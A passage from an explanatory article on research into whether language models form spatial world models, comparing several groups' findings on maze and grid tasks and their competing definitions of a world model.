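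The best model got 63% of the individual test grids right, but no model solved all ten grids for more than 24% of the puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues take this as a sign of inconsistency. But a model with an independent 63% chance on each grid would get all ten right only about 1% of the time. A rate near 24% would mean that the model had a reliable method for some puzzles and not for others, a difference that average accuracy doesn't show.

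### Where the researchers disagree

The conclusions about mazes and grids are largely compatible. Li and colleagues deny only that language models have "robust" spatial world models, so the models could still have the partly abstract map that Martorell describes.

Rodríguez Salgado makes a claim about how models solve mazes, not about what their activations contain. Beger and colleagues argue against inferring competence from accuracy alone, whether the score is high or low. All four positions could be true of the same model. It might have a partly abstract map, rely mostly on procedures suited to one format, and solve hard mazes by a long written search, which its accuracy would not reveal.

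The clearest disagreement is over whether abstract activity that a model does not need counts as a world model. Martorell found units that tracked spatial facts in all six formats, but silencing them barely affected the model's success with JSON coordinates. By Martorell's definition, these units can be part of an abstract model of space because they carry spatial information and respond to it in every format. Li and colleagues' definition requires a world model to be causal, so the units qualify only if they affect what the model does, perhaps in harder mazes or in the formats where Martorell did not silence them.
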